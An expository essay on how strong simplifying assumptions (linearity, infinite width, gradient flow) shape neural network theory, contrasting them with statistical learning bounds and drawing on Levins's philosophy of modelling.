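# Strong simplifying assumptions in theories of neural networks: what they yield and what they leave out

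## What a structural assumption is, and the kinds used for neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the function does some task well. Language models and image classifiers are neural networks. Engineers found most of the methods for training them by trial and error. Theorists try to work out mathematically what those methods do. They study how fast a network learns, what it learns first, how its internal representation of the inputs changes during training, and why it often generalizes, meaning that it does well on examples that were not in its training data.

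Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a network of realistic size and design, so theorists often begin by assuming something that isn't true of the networks people use, for instance that the network is linear, or infinitely wide, or that it learns in infinitely small steps. Researchers disagree about how useful the resulting theories are. Some think there is no other way to get exact results, and that the results often remain true even when the assumptions are far from met. Others think a false assumption can remove the structure that makes real networks work.

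### Four ingredients, all of them visible

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe any such system by four ingredients:

- The architecture is a function f(x; θ), a chain of simple linear and nonlinear operations, where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters together.
- The data are n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of inputs and desired outputs, a sample from some unknown distribution.
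- The task takes the form of a loss L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network does on the data.
- The learning rule starts from random parameters and changes them step by step, most simply by θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ).

∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Each step of this method, called gradient descent, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

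A network with two weights can show one step of gradient descent. Let f(x; θ) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x), where the nonlinearity is the "ReLU" function, max(0, z). Take a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss L = ½(f − 1)², and both weights at 0.5. The output is 0.25 and the loss is 0.281. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is (f − 1) times the other weight, or −0.375. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, both weights rise to 0.5375, the output rises to 0.289, and the loss falls to 0.253. Even in a network this small, the correct change to each weight depends on the value of the other.

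Whoever trains a network can record every weight, gradient and loss value at every step, and knows in advance the exact equation that produces them. Scientists who study most other complex systems have to infer the equation from observations. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of networks, not any hidden workings. In a large model, the two-way dependence in the toy network becomes a dependence among hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on trillions of tokens (fragments of text). The training data are only partly transparent, because anyone with access can read the examples but nobody has a formula for the distribution of English text or of photographs.

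### What theorists simplify

A structural assumption is a premise about the form of the network, its weights, its data or its learning rule that a theorist adopts to make a calculation possible. Five kinds are common in neural network theory.

- Architecture: delete the nonlinearity from every layer, and what remains is a deep linear network, a product of matrices applied to the input.
- Size: let the width, the number of units in each layer, grow without bound, so that the behavior of the whole population of units replaces the behavior of each one.
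- Weights: treat them as independent random draws, as Radford Neal did in 1994 when he observed that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and random weights is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution (the essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* traces a whole line of later work to this result).
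- Data: suppose that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution, which has a formula, in place of the unknown distribution of images or text.
- Learning rule: replace the separate steps of gradient descent with continuous motion, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), which goes by the name of gradient flow.

The task has no entry of its own because the usual choice in theory, squared error, is also one that practitioners make.

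Theorists usually make more than one assumption. Neal's result combines an assumption about size with one about the weights. The best-known analysis of deep linear networks, by Saxe and colleagues in 2014, needed four by Simon and colleagues' account: linear layers, gradient flow, inputs whose components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and starting weights already aligned with the task. When a prediction from such a theory fails on a real network, the failure alone does not show which assumption is responsible.

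An assumption is strong if few or no real systems satisfy it exactly, and weak if most do. Infinite width is as strong as an assumption can be, because no computer can hold an infinitely wide network. Linearity is also strong, because engineers could build deep linear networks but have little use for them. The assumption that a network is a composition of layers is weak. Strength in this sense doesn't measure how much error an assumption adds to a prediction. For example, gradient flow assumes infinitely small training steps, which no training run has. Under gradient flow, the toy network's output obeys df/dt = 2f(1 − f), with the solution f(t) = 1/(1 + 3e^(−2t)). One gradient step of size 0.1 corresponds to a time of 0.1. The formula then gives 0.2893 and the actual step gives 0.2889, so the assumption hardly matters. It begins to matter at a step size of 1, where the formula gives 0.711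 and the actual step gives 0.766.

### Idealizations, approximations and limits

Not every premise in a theory is false, and the literature does not always distinguish between the different kinds. In the monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) compares theories of deep learning by their assumptions. Zhao warns that the same observed phenomenon may be idealized in several incompatible ways, and therefore labels theorems, proof sketches and empirical laws separately.

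An idealization is a premise that its users know to be false of the system they want to describe. An approximation is an inexact statement whose error someone can estimate. For example, a body falling through thin air with friction coefficient k has speed v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)), which expands to gt − gkt²/2 + …. Keeping only the first term, v = gt, is an approximation, and the first dropped term gives the size of the error, about 5% after one second if k is 0.1 per second. Assuming that the body falls in a vacuum is an idealization, and it leads to the same formula. The example is from *Approximation and Idealization* by the philosopher of science Norton (2011), who draws the distinction slightly differently. For him, an idealization introduces a second system, real or fictitious, while an approximation only describes the original system inexactly.

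The same premise can move from one class to the other when somebody supplies the missing estimate, as happened with gradient flow. Gradient descent is the result of solving the gradient flow equation numerically by Euler's method, and numerical analysts already had a theorem on that method's error. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) uses the theorem to derive, for any tolerance and any length of training time, a step size below which gradient descent stays within the tolerance of the flow. This step size depends on the curvature of the loss around the flow's path, and in the worst case it shrinks exponentially as training time grows. The result therefore does not justify assuming gradient flow in every case, but a theorist can measure the curvature to find out whether the assumption is justified in a particular one.

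Their theorem also contains a limit and a regularity condition. A limit describes what happens as some quantity grows or shrinks. Here, the path of gradient descent approaches that of gradient flow as η goes to zero. This statement is true, and a false assumption enters only when someone replaces the actual value with the limiting one. A regularity condition rules out badly behaved cases. Here the loss must be twice continuously differentiable, so that neither its slope nor its curvature jumps. Such conditions are usually weak, but the ReLU function violates this one because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

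Empirical laws differ from assumptions because researchers observe them. Within one family of architectures, the loss on held-out data falls as a power law in computation, amount of data and number of parameters. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory yet predicts the exponents across realistic settings. A theorist may use such a law as an assumption, but the evidence for it comes from measurement.

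### A hard case: infinite width

Infinite width can fall into more than one class, depending on how it is read. As a limit, it is a claim that some quantity approaches a definite value over a sequence of ever wider finite networks. As an idealization, it is a claim about a network that actually has infinitely many units. The two readings can give different results, as Norton shows with a geometrical example. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. But the infinite cylinder it becomes in the limit has a ratio of 2. The limit of the ratios therefore describes a long ellipsoid very well, while the infinite cylinder describes it badly.

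The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats the infinite-width network as an idealization and finds it a poor model of deep networks, because its hidden layers keep the random representations they had before training, while real multilayer networks learn new ones. The limit correctly describes the trend in such networks, whose representations change less and less as they get wider, but the networks people train don't behave like the limit. One remedy is to treat the limit as the first term of an approximation. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes an expansion in the ratio of depth to width, L/N, whose further terms restore the interactions between units that the strict limit removes. For 10 layers of 1,000 units, the ratio is 0.01. Another remedy is to take a different limit. The textbook's finding holds for one way of shrinking the weights as the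 width grows, and under a different scaling even an infinitely wide network changes its representations. The assumption of infinite width is therefore incomplete until the theorist specifies how the weights scale.

Many theorists nonetheless believe that practical networks are noisy, finite versions of some infinite model, as a weather simulation on a grid is a finite version of a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has made it precise or proved it. They say it would be refuted by evidence that finite size brings a general benefit that no other method can provide.

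### Coverage, reach and concreteness

People praise results in this field as "general" in two different senses. A theory's coverage is the range of systems that satisfy its assumptions. Its reach is the range of systems for which its conclusions hold, whether or not they satisfy the assumptions. If the proof is valid, the conclusions hold wherever the assumptions do, so reach is at least as wide as coverage. How much wider is an empirical question that the proof doesn't settle.

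A result can easily be general in either sense if its conclusion is empty. For example, every classifier errs on at most 100% of new examples. A result is concrete when it yields a number or a mechanism that an experiment could contradict, such as a predicted error rate or a claim about which part of a task a network learns first. Simon and colleagues make falsifiable quantitative predictions a defining feature of the theory they hope for. Mechanisms are harder to define than numbers. The online essay *Mean field sequence* proposes that interpreting a mechanism in a real network means finding an idealized model that we understand and that explains the real network's behavior well. On that view, reach is part of understanding a mechanism.

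The ideal gas law shows that a theory can have wide reach with no coverage. The law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. Its textbook derivation assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. Every real molecule takes up space and attracts others, so the theory has no coverage. Yet the law predicts that PV/nRT is exactly 1, and the measured value for air at 300 K and atmospheric pressure is 0.9999. At the same temperature, the value is still 0.993 at 100 bar, but it is 1.32 at 500 bar. At 100 K and 20 bar, air is a liquid and the value is 0.09, so the law overstates the volume by a factor of 11.

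Physicists also know why the ideal gas law fails. OpenStax's *Non-Ideal Gas Behavior* gives the corrected equation that Johannes van der Waals worked out in the 1870s, (P + n²a/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, where a measures the attraction between the molecules of a particular gas and b measures their size. Both corrections become small at low pressure, when few molecules share a large volume. A theorist can use this equation to predict roughly where the ideal gas law is accurate.

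For air at 300 K, PV/nRT climbs back through exactly 1 somewhere between 100 and 150 bar. The gas is then more than a hundred times denser than at atmospheric pressure, and both false assumptions are less accurate than at lower pressures. The prediction is still correct because attraction between the molecules lowers the ratio, their volume raises it, and at that point the two errors cancel. An accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that the neglected effects are small. We need tests across a range of conditions to distinguish a law that holds widely from one that happens to be right at a single point.

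Most theories of neural networks do not yet have an equivalent of the air table or van der Waals's equation. Theorists make strong assumptions to get concrete results, and accept that the resulting theory may cover few cases or none. For each theory, they have to determine how far the results extend and whether the assumption that made the calculation possible also removed what the theory was supposed to explain.

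## What theories with weak assumptions can and cannot say

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of machine learning, makes weak assumptions. The network can be nonlinear and of any finite size, and the data can follow any distribution. The main assumption is that the training examples and all future examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The theorems bound the generalization gap, which is the difference between a classifier's error rate on new examples and its error rate on the training examples. A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest value the gap could take, and non-vacuous bounds are hard to find for neural networks.

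### A bound that holds for every distribution

If someone chooses a single classifier before looking at the data and then tests it on n examples, its true error rate exceeds its observed error rate by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities. With 50,000 examples, setting this probability limit to 5% gives a t of 0.0055, about half a percentage point.

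Training breaks the condition, because it chooses the classifier by its performance on those same examples. If 1,000 people each flip a coin ten times, somebody will probably get ten heads, and that person's record says nothing about their next flip. The remedy is to demand that the inequality hold for every classifier that training could have chosen. Let H be the set of these classifiers and |H| their number. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the "union bound"), so the probability that any classifier in H has a gap above t is at most |H|e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

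gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

A uniform convergence guarantee holds for all members of a class at once. This one includes nothing about how the network works or what the data look like.

A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11.1 million. With 50,000 training examples, 2n is 100,000 and the bound is √111, or about 10.5, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only with more than 5.5 million examples, and reaches 0.1 at about 555 million. With the original 50,000 examples, a bound of 0.1 would require a network with at most about 90 parameters.

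More refined theories replace ln|H| with other measures of a class's capacity. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best member of the class matches random labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain the field's central theorem: a class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite, and the guarantee is tighter when the capacity is smaller. This theorem justified the textbook advice to keep models simple or penalize complexity. Large neural networks seemed to go against this advice, yet they generalized. One possible explanation was that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent.

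### The random-label experiments

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that explanation with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained standard networks without changing any settings. In other runs they corrupted only some of the labels, applied one fixed shuffle of the pixels to all images, shuffled each image's pixels differently, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still fitted the training data. The results with all explicit regularizers (devices meant to prevent overfitting) switched off were:

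| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and total training time rose only by a small constant factor. The loss started falling sooner with random pixels and Gaussian noise than with random labels, perhaps because such inputs lie further apart than natural images of the same class. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for them. The group also proved that a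 two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any values on n points in d dimensions. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this is 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

The small Inception network has a gap of 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Both runs use the same architecture, size, optimizer and settings, so no property of these alone can explain the small gap with true labels. This rules out explanations based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity, which is close to its maximum of 1 for a class that fits random labels. It also rules out uniform stability, a measure of how much the trained network could change if one example were different, because uniform stability does not depend on the labels.

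The evidence on explicit regularizers is more mixed. Switching off random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only slightly, from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, switching off all regularizers lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Networks can therefore generalize without regularizers, but the 18-point drop on ImageNet is large. One network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels at all when trained with weight decay.

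The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular function that training finds. Zhang and colleagues looked at one of these, that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. In a linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an equivalent method had a test error of only 1.2%. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6% but raised the size (norm) of the solution from 220 to 390, so small weights are at best part of the explanation.

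The experiments did not refute any theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a guarantee that holds for the worst possible distribution requires low capacity, but a network can do well on an actual distribution without such a guarantee.

### Bounds on the solutions that training finds

After 2016 many theorists tried to restrict H to the functions that gradient descent actually finds, usually by bounding some norm of the learned weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of the resulting bounds grew with the number of training examples m, even though the test error fell. For a five-layer network trained on MNIST one example at a time, the test error fell as m^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data cuts the error to about 30%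 of its former value and raises the bounds more than sixfold. The problem was less severe when each training step used more examples.

They then asked whether any choice of H could work, and built a case where none does. Each input has a short part and a long part. The short part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The long part is Gaussian noise with variance 32/D in each of D dimensions, where D is much larger than m. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example. Its weights on the short part become 2mu, and its weights on the long part become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label.

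The classifier's output, multiplied by the correct label, is positive when the classification is right. The short part always contributes 2mu · 2u = 4 to this product. On a new example, the long part contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(m/D), which is about 1 if D is 1,000 times m, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training example, the long part contributes about +32 because the weights contain that example's own noise vector, and the total is about 36. If the sign of the noise in every training example is reversed, the long part contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

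Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound need not hold on a small fraction δ of possible datasets, but the excluded datasets must be the same for all classifiers. Excluding one dataset from every such pair would exclude half of all datasets, so some pair remains intact. For that pair, the classifier has a tiny test error ε but an error of 1 on the reversed data, so the bound is at least 1 − ε. This is true even if H contains only classifiers that training produces and whose test error is at most ε.

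Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although its error on ordinary test points was low and kept falling with more data. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities around the training points, which rarely affect new examples. Their proof covers only the cases they constructed, and only bounds that limit the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do. Uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with explicit regularization.

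### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

There is an older argument that learning requires assumptions. Suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with the label 0 or 1, and the training data show the labels of six. Sixteen labelings of the ten inputs agree with the data, and eight of them give the label 1 to any given unseen input. If all labelings are equally likely, every prediction for that input has a one-half chance of being right, whatever algorithm made it. This is the simplest form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in 1996. It implies that a learner can beat chance on unseen inputs only if some labelings are more likely than others and the learner favors the more likely ones. Researchers call a learner's tendency to favor some labelings over others its inductive bias.

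The no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out a general-purpose learning algorithm, though people often conclude that it does. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that the uniform distribution over labelings is itself an assumption, under which training data are no evidence about test labels. This distribution puts nearly all its weight on labelings without any pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 labelings have a description even ten bits shorter than the plain list of labels. Real problems are not like this, so *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the theorem's practical relevance depend on how real problems are distributed and how well a learner's bias matches them.

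The theorem is also consistent with uniform convergence. A small class of functions has a small gap between training and test error on every distribution, but on most distributions its training error will be high. The theorem concerns what a learner must assume, not what a theorist must assume. The weak assumption that real labels have patterns is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion, and the theorem gives no reason to assume infinite width or Gaussian data.

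### Charging each function its own price

The first bound treats all functions in H alike. A theorist can instead give each function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δP(h). The same two steps as before then yield

gap(h) ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that equal weights give the earlier formula. With unequal weights, the bound depends on the weight of the function that training found instead of the size of H. A common choice is to fix a file format and assign the weight 2^(−L) to a function whose file takes L bits. If the million-parameter network compresses to 1,000 bytes, the bound falls from 10.5 to 0.24. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to a network chosen at random from a distribution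 Q. The bound then depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between Q and P, which measures how far Q departs from P.

One can use this kind of bound to distinguish real labels from random ones. A function that reproduces n random labels in ten classes takes at least about n·log₂10 bits to store, so its bound is at least √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, for any n. This bound is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing.

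Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that the approach works on actual networks. According to Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), their PAC-Bayes bounds on MNIST were non-vacuous for true labels and vacuous for noisy ones. Wilson also cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

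Such bounds often held for an altered network rather than the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the noisy weights gives a good bound for the tiny classifier that remains, but no bound of this kind extends to the original classifier. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds are also nearly vacuous there. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, which covered heavily compressed versions of models with over 800 million parameters. According to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

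The 2024 work got around this by counting tokens instead of documents as data points, which makes n far larger, and extended the guarantee to models of up to 70 billion parameters. But the new guarantee holds the training contexts fixed and covers only a fresh draw of the next token, so it does not directly bound the loss on new documents.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightens this kind of bound for models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. In its worked estimate, a model stored at 3 bits per parameter has a training loss of about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits) and a gap of at most 1.8 nats, for a total of at most about 3.8. A uniform guess among about 7 tokens would give a loss of 2 nats, and one among about 45 would give 3.8,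 while the full vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The bound is therefore far from vacuous, but it is also far above the observed gap, which is extremely small.

The largest term in that estimate is proportional to the number of bits per parameter. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number to about one. A "student" model trains on its own generated text, while a stronger "teacher" picks which samples to use. Anyone with the student's starting point and the random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the file encoding the student needs to record only the picks, which take few bits when student and teacher nearly agree. The file's length depends on how much the student learned, not on its parameter count. Qiu and colleagues report the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters, and the bounds get tighter as models grow. The guarantee applies to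 the student, whose loss stays close to the teacher's.

### Where the structure comes in

Wilson concludes that generalization in deep learning never required new theory. In Wilson's view, a learner needs a large class of functions, rather than a small one, and a soft preference for simple functions among those that fit. Wilson's example is a polynomial of degree 150 in which the penalty on each coefficient doubles with every degree. It fits a reasonable curve to data from a simple curve, and it can also fit pure noise exactly. Gaussian processes reproduce the CIFAR-10 results with noisy labels. Wilson also cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until the training loss was low, and the resulting networks generalized competitively with those trained by gradient descent.

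These examples are good evidence that fitting noise and still generalizing is not unique to neural networks. But the polynomial's preference for simplicity comes from a penalty that someone designed to favor simple functions. Since nobody designed this preference into neural networks, it is part of what needs explaining. Wilson partly acknowledges this, and calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger preference for compressible functions.

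Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Classical theorems link generalization to the capacity of a class of functions, whatever the data, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. How simple a function is also depends on the language that describes it. A compression bound is tight only if functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is a substantive assumption about the data. Wilson argues that the choice of language matters little, because switching programming languages adds at most the length of a translating program, typically some kilobytes, while datasets can run to terabytes. This is convincing for language models but less so for CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 images, so that one extra kilobyte pushes the bound to at least 0.24.

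The inequality assumes nothing about the data except independent draws, and the token-level versions don't need even that. A badly chosen P only makes the bound looser. Structure enters when someone measures the file. A short file is an observation about one network and one dataset, and the guarantee follows without any false premise. But expecting a short file in advance requires assuming that the data have patterns the chosen code can express.

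Some recent bounds build a lot of structure into P. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts the bits needed to describe how further training changed an already trained language model, but not the bits needed to describe the original model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), which studies automatic prompt selection, finds that bounds with uninformative weights can be vacuous when data are few, and that informative weights help if they capture structure in the data.

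This makes the bounds useful for certifying a network that already exists, but less useful for explaining it. The length of a file doesn't show which patterns the network has stored or how gradient descent found them, and theorists who defend strong assumptions argue that weaker ones cannot provide that explanation.

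## The argument for strong assumptions, premise by premise

Theorists rarely write out their argument for strong assumptions in full, but it needs four premises:

1. A strong assumption makes the system solvable, and the solution shows a mechanism.
2. The mechanism persists, at least approximately, when the theorist drops the assumption.
3. Where the mechanism does not persist, experiments can show this.
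4. Weaker assumptions do not give comparably concrete results.

Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that making strong assumptions is a useful way to study neural networks. The claim that it is the only way also requires premise 4.

Population biologists had much the same argument in the 1960s. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of an ecological community would need perhaps 100 simultaneous differential equations and hundreds of parameters. Nobody could measure all the parameters, computers could not solve the equations, and even a solution would mean nothing to us. Anyone who trains a neural network can read off its parameters, and a computer works through the equations in every training run, but the result is still a list of numbers, often billions of them, that means nothing to us.

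Levins concluded that no manageable model can be as general, as realistic and as precise as one would like, so modelers have to give something up. Many fishery biologists gave up generality and made exact predictions for particular species. Levins preferred to give up precision and predicted only comparisons, such as which of two kinds of species would have the broader niche. Physicists who moved into biology usually gave up realism, writing equations that led to exact results but left out time lags and the animals' physiological state. Theorists who make strong assumptions about neural networks follow the physicists' strategy, while the bounds of statistical learning theory are general and realistic but imprecise.

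### Premise 1: the solution shows a mechanism

The two-weight network illustrates premise 1. Suppose it learns by gradient flow, as before, but both weights start at the same small value ε. Its output then reaches half its target of 1 after a time of about ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 6.9 for ε = 0.001.

The equations also show why learning starts slowly. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are small, neither can grow quickly, and the output stays near zero for a while before it rises. Recording the loss would reveal this flat stretch, but the solution also explains it and shows that a start ten times smaller delays learning by ln 10, or 2.3 units of time.

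One objection is that a formula can match a phenomenon without describing any mechanism behind it. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) built a deliberately absurd example in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They took published cases of double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets more parameters, and grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data perfectly. They rounded the networks' parameters and counted the prime numbers among them, and the count closely tracked test performance for both phenomena. One could invent a story in which training favors prime-valued weights, but a training method based on that story would not help.

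Jeffares and van der Schaar respond to their own example by saying that an explanation has to predict something beyond the data that suggested it. The formula for the two weights meets this requirement in a small way, because it gives the delay for any small starting value and shows what to change to remove the delay.

They also ask whether a phenomenon is worth explaining. In 2024, 149 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, mentioned double descent, grokking or "lottery tickets" (small subnetworks that can match the whole network when trained alone). But they say that grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and that double descent tends to disappear with the regularization practitioners normally use. They argue that such puzzles are valuable mostly as tests of broader theories. Double descent, for instance, contradicts the textbook rule that once a model has begun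 to overfit, making it larger will not help. This seems a good way to choose which solvable models to build, but it isn't an argument against strong assumptions themselves.

### Premise 2: the mechanism persists

Levins writes that people who work with unrealistic equations hope that many of the false assumptions will cancel out, that small departures from realism will cause only small errors in the conclusions, and that the pattern of errors will show which complication to add next. The hope that errors stay small is premise 2, and the hope that they are informative is close to premise 3. Cancellation is a poor basis for a theory, as the compressed air example showed.

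Small changes to a model can also reverse its conclusion. Levins gives the example that species which multiply faster have smaller average populations. This claim follows from the logistic equation, dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K, where x is the population, r is its rate of increase and K is the population that the environment can support. The biologist Egbert Leigh also derived it from equations for many predators and prey that contain no K. But in both models, a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster, an effect nobody had intended r to have. Adding a term, −px, for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r). If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 900 when r is 1.

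Levins proposed guarding against such artifacts by analyzing the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share one biological assumption. He described our truth as "the intersection of independent lies" and called a result "robust" if all the models lead to something similar.

Levins's main example is the claim that species evolve broad niches in uncertain environments. One of his models assumes that an organism has a fixed total amount of fitness to divide among conditions. Suppose the total is 2, and 70% of years are wet and 30% dry. A specialist population that puts everything into wet years doubles in each of them and dies out in the first dry year. A generalist population that puts 1.4 into wet years and 0.6 into dry ones grows by a factor of 1.4^0.7 × 0.6^0.3, or 1.09, in a typical year. If every individual meets both conditions every year, in the same proportions,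 only the average matters. The specialist then grows by a factor of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the generalist by only 1.16. Variation over time therefore favors the generalist, while fine-grained variation in space favors the specialist. Levins reached similar conclusions with a model of discrete habitats and with one that included genetics.

In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1993), the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to this method, arguing that agreement between models is not evidence. Their reasoning, as Lehtinen explains it in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, is that deriving a result from several sets of assumptions produces no new data, so it should not change how well confirmed the result is. A result that follows from all of the models must be true if one of them is true, but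 theorists of neural networks know that all of their solvable models are false. Orzack and Sober also concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

Levins's own example about growth rates supports their objection. Two quite different models agreed, but the result was fragile because both had the same unintended property.

The best reply is to claim only that a robust result follows from the shared assumption and doesn't depend on the particular simplifications in each model. Whether the shared assumption holds in the real system is a separate, empirical question. Lehtinen adds that the evidence can be indirect, because a model usually has many results, and a test of one may support another. For instance, if experiments confirm what a group of models predicts about the order in which a network learns, this is some evidence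 for what the same models predict about generalization. Philosophers remain divided on whether robustness can confirm a result. Harris lists Michael Weisberg and Elisabeth Lloyd among those who think it can, and Nancy Cartwright among those who deny it.

Weisberg defended Levins's use of several idealized models in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006). His *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes three reasons to idealize. A "Galilean" idealization makes a problem tractable, and its users intend to remove it later. A "minimalist" one keeps only the factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. In "multiple-models" idealization, scientists build several incompatible models and don't expect a single best one to replace them. How long someone should keep an assumption despite its errors depends on their reason for making it. Someone who assumes infinite width as a Galilean idealization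 expects errors and plans to correct them. For a minimalist, any large error means the model leaves out something that matters.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice go further in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), arguing that a model can explain a system it hardly resembles. In one of their examples, identical particles hop along a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. No real fluid is like this, but the model reproduces the large-scale patterns of flow. They think it explains these patterns because physicists can show that the model's differences from real fluids don't affect the patterns. Physicists call a group of systems with the same large-scale behavior a universality class. Marc Lange replied in 2015 that this doesn't account for why the model explains the fluid and not the other way around, since both belong to the class. He also argued that the proposal risks reducing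 to the view it was meant to replace, that a model explains by sharing the relevant features with its target.

Either way, someone has to show that the omitted details don't matter, and for neural networks the evidence is still indirect. Simon and colleagues cite experiments in which image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same random noise. This suggests that some details of architecture make little difference. But the experiments only compare real networks with one another, so they don't show that a linear or infinitely wide network belongs in the same class.

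### Premise 3: experiments can find the failures

Neural networks are unusually good subjects for testing idealized theories. A researcher can train a network that nearly satisfies an assumption and then make it more realistic step by step, whereas an ecologist can't hold the climate constant to match a model. Such experiments have already shown that linearized networks, a solvable kind that does not learn features, often need far more training examples than real networks do, so the theory's predictions are too pessimistic.

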